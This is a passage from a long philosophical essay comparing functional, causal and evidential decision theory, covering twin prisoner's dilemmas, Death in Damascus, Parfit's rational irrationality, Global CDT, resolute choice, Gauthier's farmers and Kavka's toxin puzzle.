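The formula does not specify what it means for something to happen "given π". This matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where a policy is just an act, so going back to the prior makes no difference.

A causal reasoner lets q be the chance that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. So she defects, the copy reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

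An FDT agent recognizes that she and the copy follow the same reasoning. She gets $1,000,000 if it leads both to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads both to defect. She never considers the two outcomes in which they choose differently, because the same reasoning from the same starting point can't reach two conclusions.

The copy needn't be perfect for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff. If it matches her choice with probability m, the expected payoff is m × $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,001,000 − m × $1,000,000 for defecting. Cooperating therefore pays more on average when m is above 0.5005, the same accuracy above which one-boxing pays more when the box is closed. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing that the two problems have the same structure.

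On this view, the agent should choose the answer her decision procedure gives, and that answer affects more than her own act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts this most bluntly. It argues that because the agent is free to cooperate or defect, she controls her algorithm, and because her twin's algorithm is the same one, she controls that too, even though no signal passes between their rooms.

Many readers object to the word "control". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal reasoners face the same difficulty if the world is deterministic. A deterministic agent will perform only one act, and the other acts she considers were never going to happen. If she may still imagine performing those acts, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to forbid her from imagining that her decision procedure gives a different answer.

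### What depends on the procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the two rooms subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one human and one alien, would agree on a sum even with no shared history to explain it. They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case, since a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

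Their formula for FDT changes CDT's in two places:

choose the act a that maximises E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of logical as well as causal dependencies. The intervention fixes the procedure's output for the input x, rather than a physical movement, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. The observation x no longer alters the probabilities and only determines which output the agent is setting. So an FDT agent who sees a full box imagines an empty one when she considers taking both boxes.

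*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from a case in which leaving out such links seems plainly wrong. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts people perfectly, and yesterday he wrote down the city where the man would be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Since Death will be wherever the man is, the man can save only the $1,000, so under FDT he should stay.

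CDT has trouble advising the man. If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. If he expects to flee, staying looks better. James Joyce, who defends CDT, has him deliberate until the two look equally good. This happens when his probability of staying, s, satisfies (1 − s) × $1,000,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so s = 0.5005. He then values either city at $499,500, as though he had an even chance of living, although he knows he will die. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict and that would give him a real one-half chance of living. By his own calculation the coin is no better than what he has, so he turns it down.

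Refusing to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of survival is hard to defend. But an EDT agent would also stay in Damascus, and would buy the coin. The case is evidence that causal links are not the only ones that matter, but it gives no reason to rank policies by probabilities that the agent's observations have made out of date.

### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

EDT does worse in a case about a letter and termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house is infested, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites. An EDT agent who receives it therefore pays, though paying doesn't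 affect whether her house has termites.

If t is the chance of an infestation, the two policies lose on average:

- pay on receiving the letter: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- refuse: t × $1,000,000

Refusing saves $1,000 whenever the house has no termites, because the predictor then doesn't send the letter. CDT also recommends refusing, for the simpler reason that paying can't get rid of termites.

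Soares uses the case to explain what he thinks decisions do. A letter may or may not arrive, and the house may or may not have termites, so there are four combinations. Because the predictor is accurate, only two are possible for an agent who pays: a letter and no termites, or termites and no letter. For an agent who refuses, only the other two are possible: both a letter and termites, or neither. The agent can't affect whether there are termites, but her decision settles which pair of outcomes is consistent. He thinks every decision works this way. A procedure that compares options and outputs the best one makes it contradictory for itself to output a worse one, much as a tax program is written so that the only consistent thing for the computer to do is produce the tax return.

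In a simpler example, an agent can take $1 or $100. Someone tells her that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disturbed her brain, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent believes this and takes the $1, so the statement stays true of her. If the agent follows CDT or FDT, she takes the $100 and the statement turns out to be false.

The difficulty comes when the agent is already in the bad situation. Soares's answer is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". An agent can't escape a real situation by making it inconsistent. But a predictor has to consider what she would do in situations that may never occur, and what she would do there affects how he treats her. This answer is convincing if the predictor is perfect, because the agent then never really faces a demand she would refuse. If he sometimes errs, her policy makes the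 bad situation rare rather than impossible, and once she is in it she can't deny that it has happened. Her reason for refusing must then be that the situation was unlikely, so the argument again depends on the prior.

### The objection that the theory is undefined

A function has only one output for a given input. If FDT recommends one box, then the claim that it recommends two is mathematically false, like the claim that 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336. To evaluate the option she will reject, an FDT agent has to reason from a mathematical impossibility, which philosophers call counterpossible reasoning.

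It isn't clear what she should imagine. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog essay, gives five readings of the arithmetical example, each describing a different world. If the example is taken literally, one can subtract the same amount from both sides to get 0 ≠ 0, and then no number equals itself. Alternatively, addition might have a single exception, the plus sign might stand for a different operation, "1048" might name a different number, or the right-hand side might be in base 16. Likewise, if FDT recommended two boxes, it might be a different procedure throughout or the same one with a single exception, and nothing determines how the brains and machines that run it would differ. Schwarz, whom the essay quotes, adds that in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and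 a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit the gap but regard the problem as technical. They argue that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others would have predicted them. This is a fair reply to Schwarz while the agent is still deliberating, since for all she knows either output is the real one, but it doesn't tell her what consequences to draw from each. Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalize this reasoning with graphical models and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, but Yudkowsky and Soares still list the question as open.

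Defenders add that CDT also takes its graph of causes as given. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the parallel is incomplete, because Judea Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical structure. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests discarding every supposition from which one can prove every statement, but admits that this is speculative. Even if it worked, only the decision theory's actual recommendation would remain, and the agent would have nothing to compare it with.

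MacAskill's second complaint is about what makes two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two calculators give opposite answers if the sign marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, but the same answers if it marks positive ones. MacAskill thinks no physical fact about the machines decides which is the case. This matters for FDT because its advice depends on whether a predictor is running the agent's own procedure, or something close enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves the notion of similarity between algorithms to future work.

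### Putting the link into the description

With a game tree, nobody has to imagine a fixed function having a different output, which is impossible, because the tree already specifies what happens under each strategy being compared. This covers any case for which someone can state the odds and mark the points where the agent's own choice comes up, including the hitchhiker, the open boxes, Bomb and the exact copy. The tree doesn't help with the calculators. The person who draws it also has to decide whether a driver's impression of a blushing traveller counts as a second appearance of the traveller's choice.

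A more recent defence, from June 2026, replaces the tree with a computer program. The environment is a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a utility, and the agent searches for the policy that makes the returned value highest:

Policy* = argmax Environment(Policy)

For the game against a copy, the program is very short:

```
environment(policy):
    my_move   = policy()
    twin_move = policy()
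    return my_payoff(my_move, twin_move)
```

Running the program with "cooperate" returns $1,000,000, and running it with "defect" returns $1,000. Newcomb's problem works the same way, with one call to the policy for the forecast and another for the choice. CDT treats the program as if it had an extra line that overwrites the agent's move after the predictor has read the policy. If agents could really do that, as when an unforeseeable cosmic ray flips a bit at the last moment, two-boxing would be right. On this view, CDT and FDT disagree about what is rational only because they disagree about what an agent can do to its environment.

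Program search also weakens the calculator objection. If a twin always does the reverse of what the agent does, a program can represent the twin with a line that calls the agent's policy and flips the result, so nobody has to decide whether the two run "the same" algorithm.

But the result depends on how the programmer writes the twin. Dai had already distinguished programs that call the agent's code, S, from programs that contain separate code, S′, which always gives the same outputs. Suppose the agent in fact cooperates, and the programmer writes out the twin's code in full instead of calling the policy a second time. With the actual agent in place, both versions of the program produce the same events. In the second version, however, changing the policy doesn't change the twin, so the search finds that defecting would earn $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT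 in which the agent asks how it would fare with a different decision function, and they rejected it for this reason. To get the right answer, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the new one instead, which the programmer assumes by calling the same policy in both places.

Program search handles exact copies of the agent and predictors who run its code, and the modeller can easily add random errors. But if a person predicts the agent by reading its face, the modeller must already know how that reading depends on the agent's policy.

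### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, a proposal from July 2026, is an attempt to say when an agent may assume such a link. The agent goes through four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for likely matches between its own decision process and other parts of the world. Two processes match if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other.
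3. For each match, it finds the policy that would do best if choosing it also fixed what the matching process does. It weights this result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. It adopts the best policy it has found if that beats the baseline. If not, it does what CDT recommends.

The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one into the other, whatever the sign means abroad. The agent finds matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing two systems on many inputs for any divergence, and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. Two systems need to match only in the behaviour that matters for the decision.

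This reply gives definite answers in more cases than the other two. An agent facing its copy cooperates, and one facing a predictor who simulates it takes one box. If the predictor goes only by a gene or by nationality, the agent takes both boxes, because no choice it makes would have given it a different gene or birthplace. The traveller in the desert may be unable to follow the ideal policy, and the best he can do may be to make himself truly willing to pay by dwelling on his gratitude to the driver.

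The verdict is less clear for a predictor who is merely a shrewd judge of character. Suppose the agent thinks there is a chance c that his forecast tracks its decision, and a chance r that the closed box is full if it doesn't. The baseline is r × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is worth c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × r × $1,000,000, which is higher whenever c × (1 − r) exceeds 0.001. If r is one half, a c of about 0.2% is enough to justify taking one box. Yet under the proposal, agents usually take both boxes against such a predictor. The second step must therefore produce this result by excluding matches that aren't likely enough to consider, and the proposal doesn't specify how likely a match must be.

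It also makes the right choice depend on the agent's skill. Two people in front of the same boxes may rightly choose differently if only one of them can find the link. A predictor who rewards the agent for its second-best policy will also defeat the procedure, because the procedure always adopts the best policy it has found.

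## The view that acts and dispositions get separate verdicts

The traveller in the desert needs to be someone who will pay, but once he is in town he is better off keeping his money. Some philosophers think he was right to become a man who keeps his word and is still wrong to hand over the $1,000. They apply the policy target to dispositions and the situation target to acts, so they see no conflict between the two verdicts.

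### Making oneself irrational

Parfit defends this view with a story based on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber gives him five minutes to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He takes some, and within seconds he is begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

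Taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, and while the robber is in the house the man has good reason to stay irrational. But what he does under the drug's influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to reject the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it.

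David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits the agent. He objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, but Gauthier's view still implies that they are rational.

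Parfit treats the hitchhiker in the same way. He is testing the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that his life should go as well as possible for him. The theory implies that it is irrational for the hitchhiker to pay once he is home, but also irrational for him to remain someone who never does what is worse for him, if he could become trustworthy and get a lift. If he doesn't change and spends the night in the desert, Parfit doesn't count this against the theory, just as a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate isn't at fault if the patient stays and dies.

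Anyone who follows this advice will sometimes knowingly act irrationally. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she believes is bad for her and therefore irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse overall. She therefore accepts that she will sometimes act irrationally, but denies that she is an irrational person. She admits that she could work less hard, but says she would do so only if she cared less.

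### Which principle to give up

If the traveller cares only about his life and his money, these claims can't all be true:

- It is rational for him to become someone who pays, if he can.
- If it is rational to become someone who acts in a certain way, it is rational to act in that way.
- It is never rational to take an option that one knows to be worse.

Almost everyone accepts that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays. People who judge policies conclude that taking an option known to be worse can be rational. Parfit denies that a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational.

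The robber story supports Parfit, but the robber leaves because of the drug, whatever the man does next, whereas the driver in the hitchhiker story is trying to predict whether the traveller will pay. So one could agree with Parfit about the drug and still think that an act is rational when the disposition behind it helps only because other people foresee that act.

Gauthier took a similar line on nuclear deterrence. David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and yet irrational to do so. Gauthier denied "that actions necessary to a rational policy may themselves be irrational". Parfit answered that the acts aren't necessary to the policy. He argued that the traveller needs the disposition to pay, and that paying is only an unwelcome side effect of having it. This is correct about the causes, but if the driver is 99% accurate, hardly anyone gets a lift without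 going on to pay. Dismissing the payment as a side effect assumes that only an act's effects can make it rational, which people who judge policies dispute.

Parfit gives another example that doesn't have this weakness. Two people are on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which should make it pointless to threaten him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The disposition was worth acquiring because the first man could foresee the acts it would lead to, but acting on it now means dying rather than giving up a coconut. Parfit thinks this would clearly be irrational. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational. Someone who judges policies can also accept this if such lapses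 are rare enough, so the example forces a choice between the principles but doesn't show which is right.

### Acts, characters and procedures

MacAskill puts the same idea more generally in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he calls anything a theory evaluates an "evaluative focal point". This is usually an act, but it can also be a character, a motive, a belief or a set of rules. A theory can evaluate acts directly, by their consequences, or indirectly, as the moral philosopher Brad Hooker does. He judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so on his view the right act needn't have the best consequences. UDT has the same structure, with policies in place of rules.

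MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the opponent's king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Players do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early and valuing rooks above bishops. A utilitarian may likewise do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of each lie.

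CDT and EDT are criteria for acts. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as asking, most of the time, which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime. If so, FDT is "not playing the same game" as the theories it is supposed to replace, and a causal reasoner is free to answer both questions. MacAskill proposes that for anything one can evaluate, the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. If expected utility is causal, the result is Global CDT. It gives these verdicts on the hitchhiker:

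- *His disposition.* Becoming someone who pays makes his rescue far more likely, so it is the right disposition to have.
- *His act.* In town, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing, so it is the wrong act.

MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act is irrational but results from a disposition that it is rational to have.

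He treats the prisoner's dilemma similarly. Defecting is the right act, but one should be a cooperator if the dilemma will recur, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or if others can tell what sort of person one is. None of these conditions holds in a single game against an exact copy in another room, so the agent should both defect and be a defector. Global CDT therefore matches FDT's gains only where the agent's character affects other people.

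### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz's proud blackmail victims get the same kind of gain without a new theory, because they follow CDT but care about different things. He applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma too. If a woman and her clone both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose the woman cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so she adds the two together. The total is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Staying silent is therefore never worse than confessing and may be much better, so CDT recommends it.

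In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes that if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's recommendations correct.

If an agent's desires change, the act and the disposition can get the same verdict again. Once a traveller cares about his debt to the driver, paying is a mistake only by the standard of his old desires. This works well for the rescue and blackmail cases because gratitude and pride are familiar feelings. In the open-box case, the agent would need to enjoy leaving money behind and value that pleasure at more than $1,000.

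### Commitment theory

A proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's recommendations but drops the claim that they are rational. It would rename the study of such policies "commitment theory". Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory would be about how people should bind their future selves to irrational ones.

Both sides accept that anyone who can bind himself to refuse blackmail before the blackmailer makes her forecast should do so. The proposal extends this to a "great commitment", a resolution to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, even though he regards the $1,000 as wasted. In a version of Bomb where the safe box merely covers the room in glitter, he takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to his past self, who would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid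 hours of cleaning. The proposal compares this to resolving in the evening to get up early, and leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution if doing so would kill him.

The great commitment is supposed to be good by definition, but it isn't for a causal reasoner. If a predictor filled the open boxes yesterday, resolving today to take only one can't add a million dollars to them, and may cost the agent $1,000. Committing helps the agent only with forecasts that others haven't made yet. The proposal's answer is that almost nobody has studied ordinary people closely enough for earlier forecasts to matter. That seems right for people, but not for a program whose source code someone already has, like the AI in Soares's virus example.

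Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, also thinks much of the dispute over policies is about words. He thinks people disagree less about the facts than about what decision theory is for and how to use words like "right". He expects most causal decision theorists to agree that they should stop doing what they call the right thing if they could, and should become the kind of person they would want to be. He doesn't say that the disagreement between causal and evidential reasoners is about words.

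Christiano's diagnosis fits people who have already bound themselves, since they will pay the driver whatever they call it. But suppose two travellers reach town having made no commitment and feeling no special gratitude. One thinks a decision theory should judge the act in its situation, so he keeps his $1,000. The other thinks it should judge the policy behind the act, so he pays. They would act differently even if they agreed on every definition.

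### Advising a person and designing an agent

Bentham's Bulldog argues that decision theories tell people which choices are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. Christiano says that for someone who makes AI systems, the point of decision theory is to work out how those systems should decide. He hopes nobody would want to build a system that uses CDT, and he points out that causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building one either, because doing so would have bad consequences.

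An engineer who accepts CDT and expects predictors to study her machine will build it to take one box, because building it that way is the act with the best effects in her situation. So her agreement with a defender of FDT about the design doesn't show that either is wrong about what makes an act rational.

Causal decision theory and FDT disagree about acts, and they won't always agree about which dispositions to build either. If one engineer builds both players in a twin prisoner's dilemma, she should make both cooperate under either theory, because she determines both choices. But suppose that two engineers, exact copies of each other, work in separate rooms and each builds one player. If they follow causal decision theory, each builds a defector because she can't affect the other machine, and each machine earns $1,000. If they follow FDT, both build cooperators, and each machine earns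 $1,000,000.

MacAskill expects the best design for an agent to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the world the agent will live in and how much the agent can compute. He is glad that he follows none of the three, since his brain couldn't do the calculations. Defenders of FDT reply that the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, and that a way of choosing shouldn't become correct just because a computer uses it. This is a good reason not to have one standard for people and another for machines. But an engineer usually chooses before the predictor makes a forecast, whereas the machine she builds may have to choose afterwards, as the traveller does in town.

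Christiano suggests a rough rule for people, which is to consider both the direct consequences of a choice and the consequences of others having believed that you would make it. Someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that if he were known to reveal secrets, nobody would have told him this one. The rule gives a single verdict on the act, and in the hitchhiker's case it favours paying.

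### One answer in town

The traveller at the cash machine must either pay or not pay, so it doesn't help to tell him that he should be the kind of person who pays and also that he shouldn't pay. MacAskill would say that he should follow the verdict on the act and keep his money.

By now the verdict on his disposition has changed too. Being trustworthy got him home, but if nobody will ever judge his character again, he would now be better off losing that trait, even if only for long enough to walk away. Parfit says that, in general, being trustworthy benefits us when we are negotiating an agreement, but often not when the time comes to keep it. So if Global CDT is applied afresh in town, refusing is the right act and being a refuser is the right disposition. Both verdicts now match the situation target's answer, and the policy target is useful only as advice for people who haven't yet met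 the driver.

That advice succeeds only if the traveller later does what the view calls irrational. Parfit accepts this. If the man with the drug takes it, he will then act irrationally, but it would also be irrational not to take it. Parfit argues that an acceptable theory can imply that someone can't avoid acting irrationally.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the verdicts should agree. In his view, the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this test because someone who used either theory to choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas someone who used FDT would choose FDT again. Demski thinks that distinguishing carefully between acts and procedures clarifies this objection to CDT and EDT but doesn't answer it.

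He also argues against MacAskill from within MacAskill's own framework. If anything can be a focal point, so can an algorithm's output for given inputs. Suppose the predictor in Bomb runs the agent's own algorithm. Setting its output to "take the left box" also changes the forecast, so that output is best even though the agent sees the bomb in the left box. Under Global CDT, the output would then be right and the act wrong, though the agent can't produce one without the other. MacAskill can consistently accept this, because he already holds that an irrational act can have a good source. But it makes the two verdicts even less useful to someone who has to choose a box.

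The chess comparison doesn't show that such a gap is harmless either. A player who sees a forced checkmate can drop his rules of thumb and win, and his readiness to drop them does him no harm. He needs the rules only because he can't calculate everything. A traveller who was ready to drop his trustworthiness whenever doing so benefited him would never have left the desert, however well he could calculate. Parfit's robber case is a better model for the hitchhiker, because the drug wouldn't protect the man who takes it if he could set its effects aside at will.

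### Acquiring the disposition

The advice to become trustworthy helps only people who can follow it. The traveller can't just decide to pay, because he knows that he won't. Gauthier raised a similar difficulty about deterrence, which is that if we believed retaliation would be irrational, we could not form the intention to retaliate. A traveller who has learned from Global CDT that paying is irrational may likewise be unable to form the intention to pay, and the driver may see the doubt in his face.

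Parfit replies that the robber story shows that people can sometimes acquire a disposition while believing it irrational to act on it, although they may need drugs, hypnosis or some other burdensome method. Gauthier's alternative is to believe that the act is rational, but that belief is also hard to acquire if its usefulness is the only reason to hold it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines people hiring hypnotists to give them such a belief. The hypnotists would also have to make them forget why they hold it.

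Even if the belief were easy to acquire, being useful wouldn't make it true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that this demon rewards the belief that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. He also denies that the Self-interest Theory could support a rival by implying that people should believe that rival. If the theory is true, a rival that contradicts it is false, and if the theory is false, what it implies people should believe is no evidence for the rival.

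By the same reasoning, Demski can't conclude that FDT is the correct account of rational choice just because CDT may recommend adopting it for future problems. He could still hold the principle that a good theory should recommend itself, but he would need a separate argument for it. Parfit's robber is a counterexample to any version of the principle that covers every theory of rationality.

Giving separate verdicts still leaves a practical difficulty. A traveller who thinks it rational to pay can make an honest promise on the spot, but one who thinks it irrational can do so only if he has already changed his character or would be grateful enough to pay anyway. He could avoid this difficulty by accepting resolute choice, the view that it is rational to carry out a rational plan, but he would then have to give up the claim that paying is the wrong act.

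## The view that a rational plan makes its later steps rational

Philosophers developed resolute choice in the 1980s and 1990s, before FDT and UDT, mostly through cases about intentions and promises. Its defenders think that if the traveller was right to plan on paying the driver, he is also right to pay her. They give the plan and its last step the same verdict, whereas Parfit and MacAskill give them different ones. But they have to explain how a person can have a reason to take a step that does him no good when he takes it.

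### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she fully trusts will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach her account hours before the time for drinking.

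The million is hard to win because by the afternoon she will either have it or not, and drinking can only make her ill. If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. At most, she intends to form that intention. The billionaire's contract forbids her from giving herself a new reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, or by signing an agreement that she will otherwise give everything she owns to a political party she dislikes. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

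Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, and not an inner command that people can give themselves at will. The woman has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In Kavka's view, reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

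The puzzle differs from the hitchhiker's in that the driver predicts an act, whereas the scanner only detects a state of mind at midnight. If the woman sincerely intends to drink and then unexpectedly changes her mind, she keeps both the million and her health, but she can't plan on changing her mind.

Kavka's conclusion depends on the claim that she will have no reason to drink when the time comes. If it is rational to carry out a rational plan, she will have a reason to drink, and she can form the intention tonight.

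### Three ways to handle a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. She will help him if she expects him to help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about her, and once his own crops are harvested, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. He is a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity.

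Suppose he could also hire a crew, but only today, and that his harvest is worth the following amounts to him:

```
Today
 |
 +-- hire a crew ................................. $7,000
 |
 +-- ask the neighbour
       |
       +-- she expects no help back
       |     --> he harvests alone ............... $5,000
       |
       +-- she expects help back
             --> they harvest his crops together
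                   |
                   +-- he returns the help ....... $9,000
                   +-- he doesn't ............... $10,000
```

If the neighbour never misreads him, he can handle the problem in three ways.

Under *naive choice*, he picks the plan that looks best today without asking whether he will carry it out. He knows she won't help a man who would let her down, so the best plan is to ask for help and return it, which would leave him with $9,000. But he would keep the extra $1,000 when the time came. She can tell, so she refuses. By then the crew has gone, and he ends up with $5,000.

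Under *sophisticated choice*, he starts at the end of the tree and works back. He foresees that he wouldn't return the help, and that she would therefore refuse to help him. Asking her would leave him with $5,000, so he hires the crew and gets $7,000.

If he chooses resolutely, he adopts the plan of asking for her help and returning it, and he carries it out even though he could do better by stopping halfway. She helps him because he chooses this way, and he gets $9,000. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

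The sophisticated farmer meets the situation target because he never takes an option that is worse given what he knows. Yet he earns $2,000 less than the resolute farmer, and he would pay up to that much for a device that forced him to return the help. The naive and resolute farmers adopt the same plan and differ only in what they would do at its last step. So the sophisticated farmer can't become resolute just by picking the better plan, because he would also have to think it rational to finish it.

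### From deliberation to acts

Gauthier tries to show that it is rational. He assumes that a person's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, which can include how it goes for people he cares about. The argument then runs:

1. A way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it serves that aim best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to.
2. A farmer who deliberates in a way that leads him to keep his word can make sincere promises, and so gets help that he couldn't otherwise get.
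3. His life therefore goes better if he deliberates in this way, which makes it rational.
4. An act is rational if and only if a rational way of deliberating supports it.
5. It is therefore rational for him to return the help, although he knows it will cost him $1,000.

Parfit would reply that a useful way of thinking needn't be correct, just as a useful belief needn't be true. Gauthier answers that acts differ from beliefs. Beliefs can be judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at them. His opponents assume that acts have a similar standard, which he calls success. An act succeeds if it belongs to a life that goes as well as possible from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept that standard. He thinks people want deliberation to have a good overall effect on their lives, and that getting the best result from each act matters only as far as it contributes to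 that.

MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs is a standard of this kind, so anyone who finds that principle obvious will reject step 1 or step 4. Gauthier claims only that their account makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and that an account without this defect is preferable if one exists. He doesn't claim that they contradict themselves. His argument supports his view as a coherent option, but it won't persuade someone like Parfit, who thinks a true theory can be self-defeating in this way.

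On Gauthier's account, the woman in the toxin puzzle should drink. He asks his opponents to imagine that she could have herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, the million dollars would be well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the night on the couch. His opponents agree that she should make up her mind if she can, but they still think that drinking is irrational, which is what makes it so hard for her to do so.

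### Gauthier's later test

Much of *Assure and Threaten* is about which plans deserve to be kept, since not all do. Gauthier first considers the rule that one should always act in line with one's earlier commitments. This fails when someone rashly promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier then considers keeping only commitments that were rational to make. Under that rule, a buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 could take it and refuse to pay, because he should have offered less. No seller who knew he followed this rule would deal with him.

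Under the test he settles on, it is rational to honour an assurance, even at a cost, if and only if one expects, when the time comes, that honouring it will make one's life go "better than had one given no assurance at all". The buyer should pay, because having the object for $100 is better for him than not having it. By the same test, the man with the interview should stay at home.

Gauthier's general version has the agent compare two expectations:

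- how well his life will go if he does the best thing that fits his commitments
- how well it would have gone if he had never committed himself

If the agent can expect to do at least as well by keeping to the plan as he could have expected to do had he never committed to it, he should keep to it. If he can expect to do worse, the commitment no longer counts, and he should do whatever is best for him from now on. What he could have expected without the commitment is only a benchmark. He can't go back and choose it, and the act he would have chosen in that case may not be the best one now.

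In town, the traveller who sincerely promised to pay compares $999,000 with the $0 he would have had if he had stayed in the desert without promising, so he should pay. The woman who formed the intention to drink compares a million dollars and a day's illness with no money and no illness, so she should drink.

The view gives a different result for threats. In another of Gauthier's farming stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one of them decides to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane. The second farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. Suppose that sharing the work costs her $1,000, doing it all costs her $2,000, and losing the lane costs her $5,000. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she loses $5,000, but she would have lost only $2,000 if she had never made it. So she should repair the lane herself. Since she can foresee this, she can't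 sincerely make the threat.

The difference is that the agent keeps a promise like the farmer's after it has achieved its purpose, but carries out a threat only after it has failed, though either step leaves the agent worse off.

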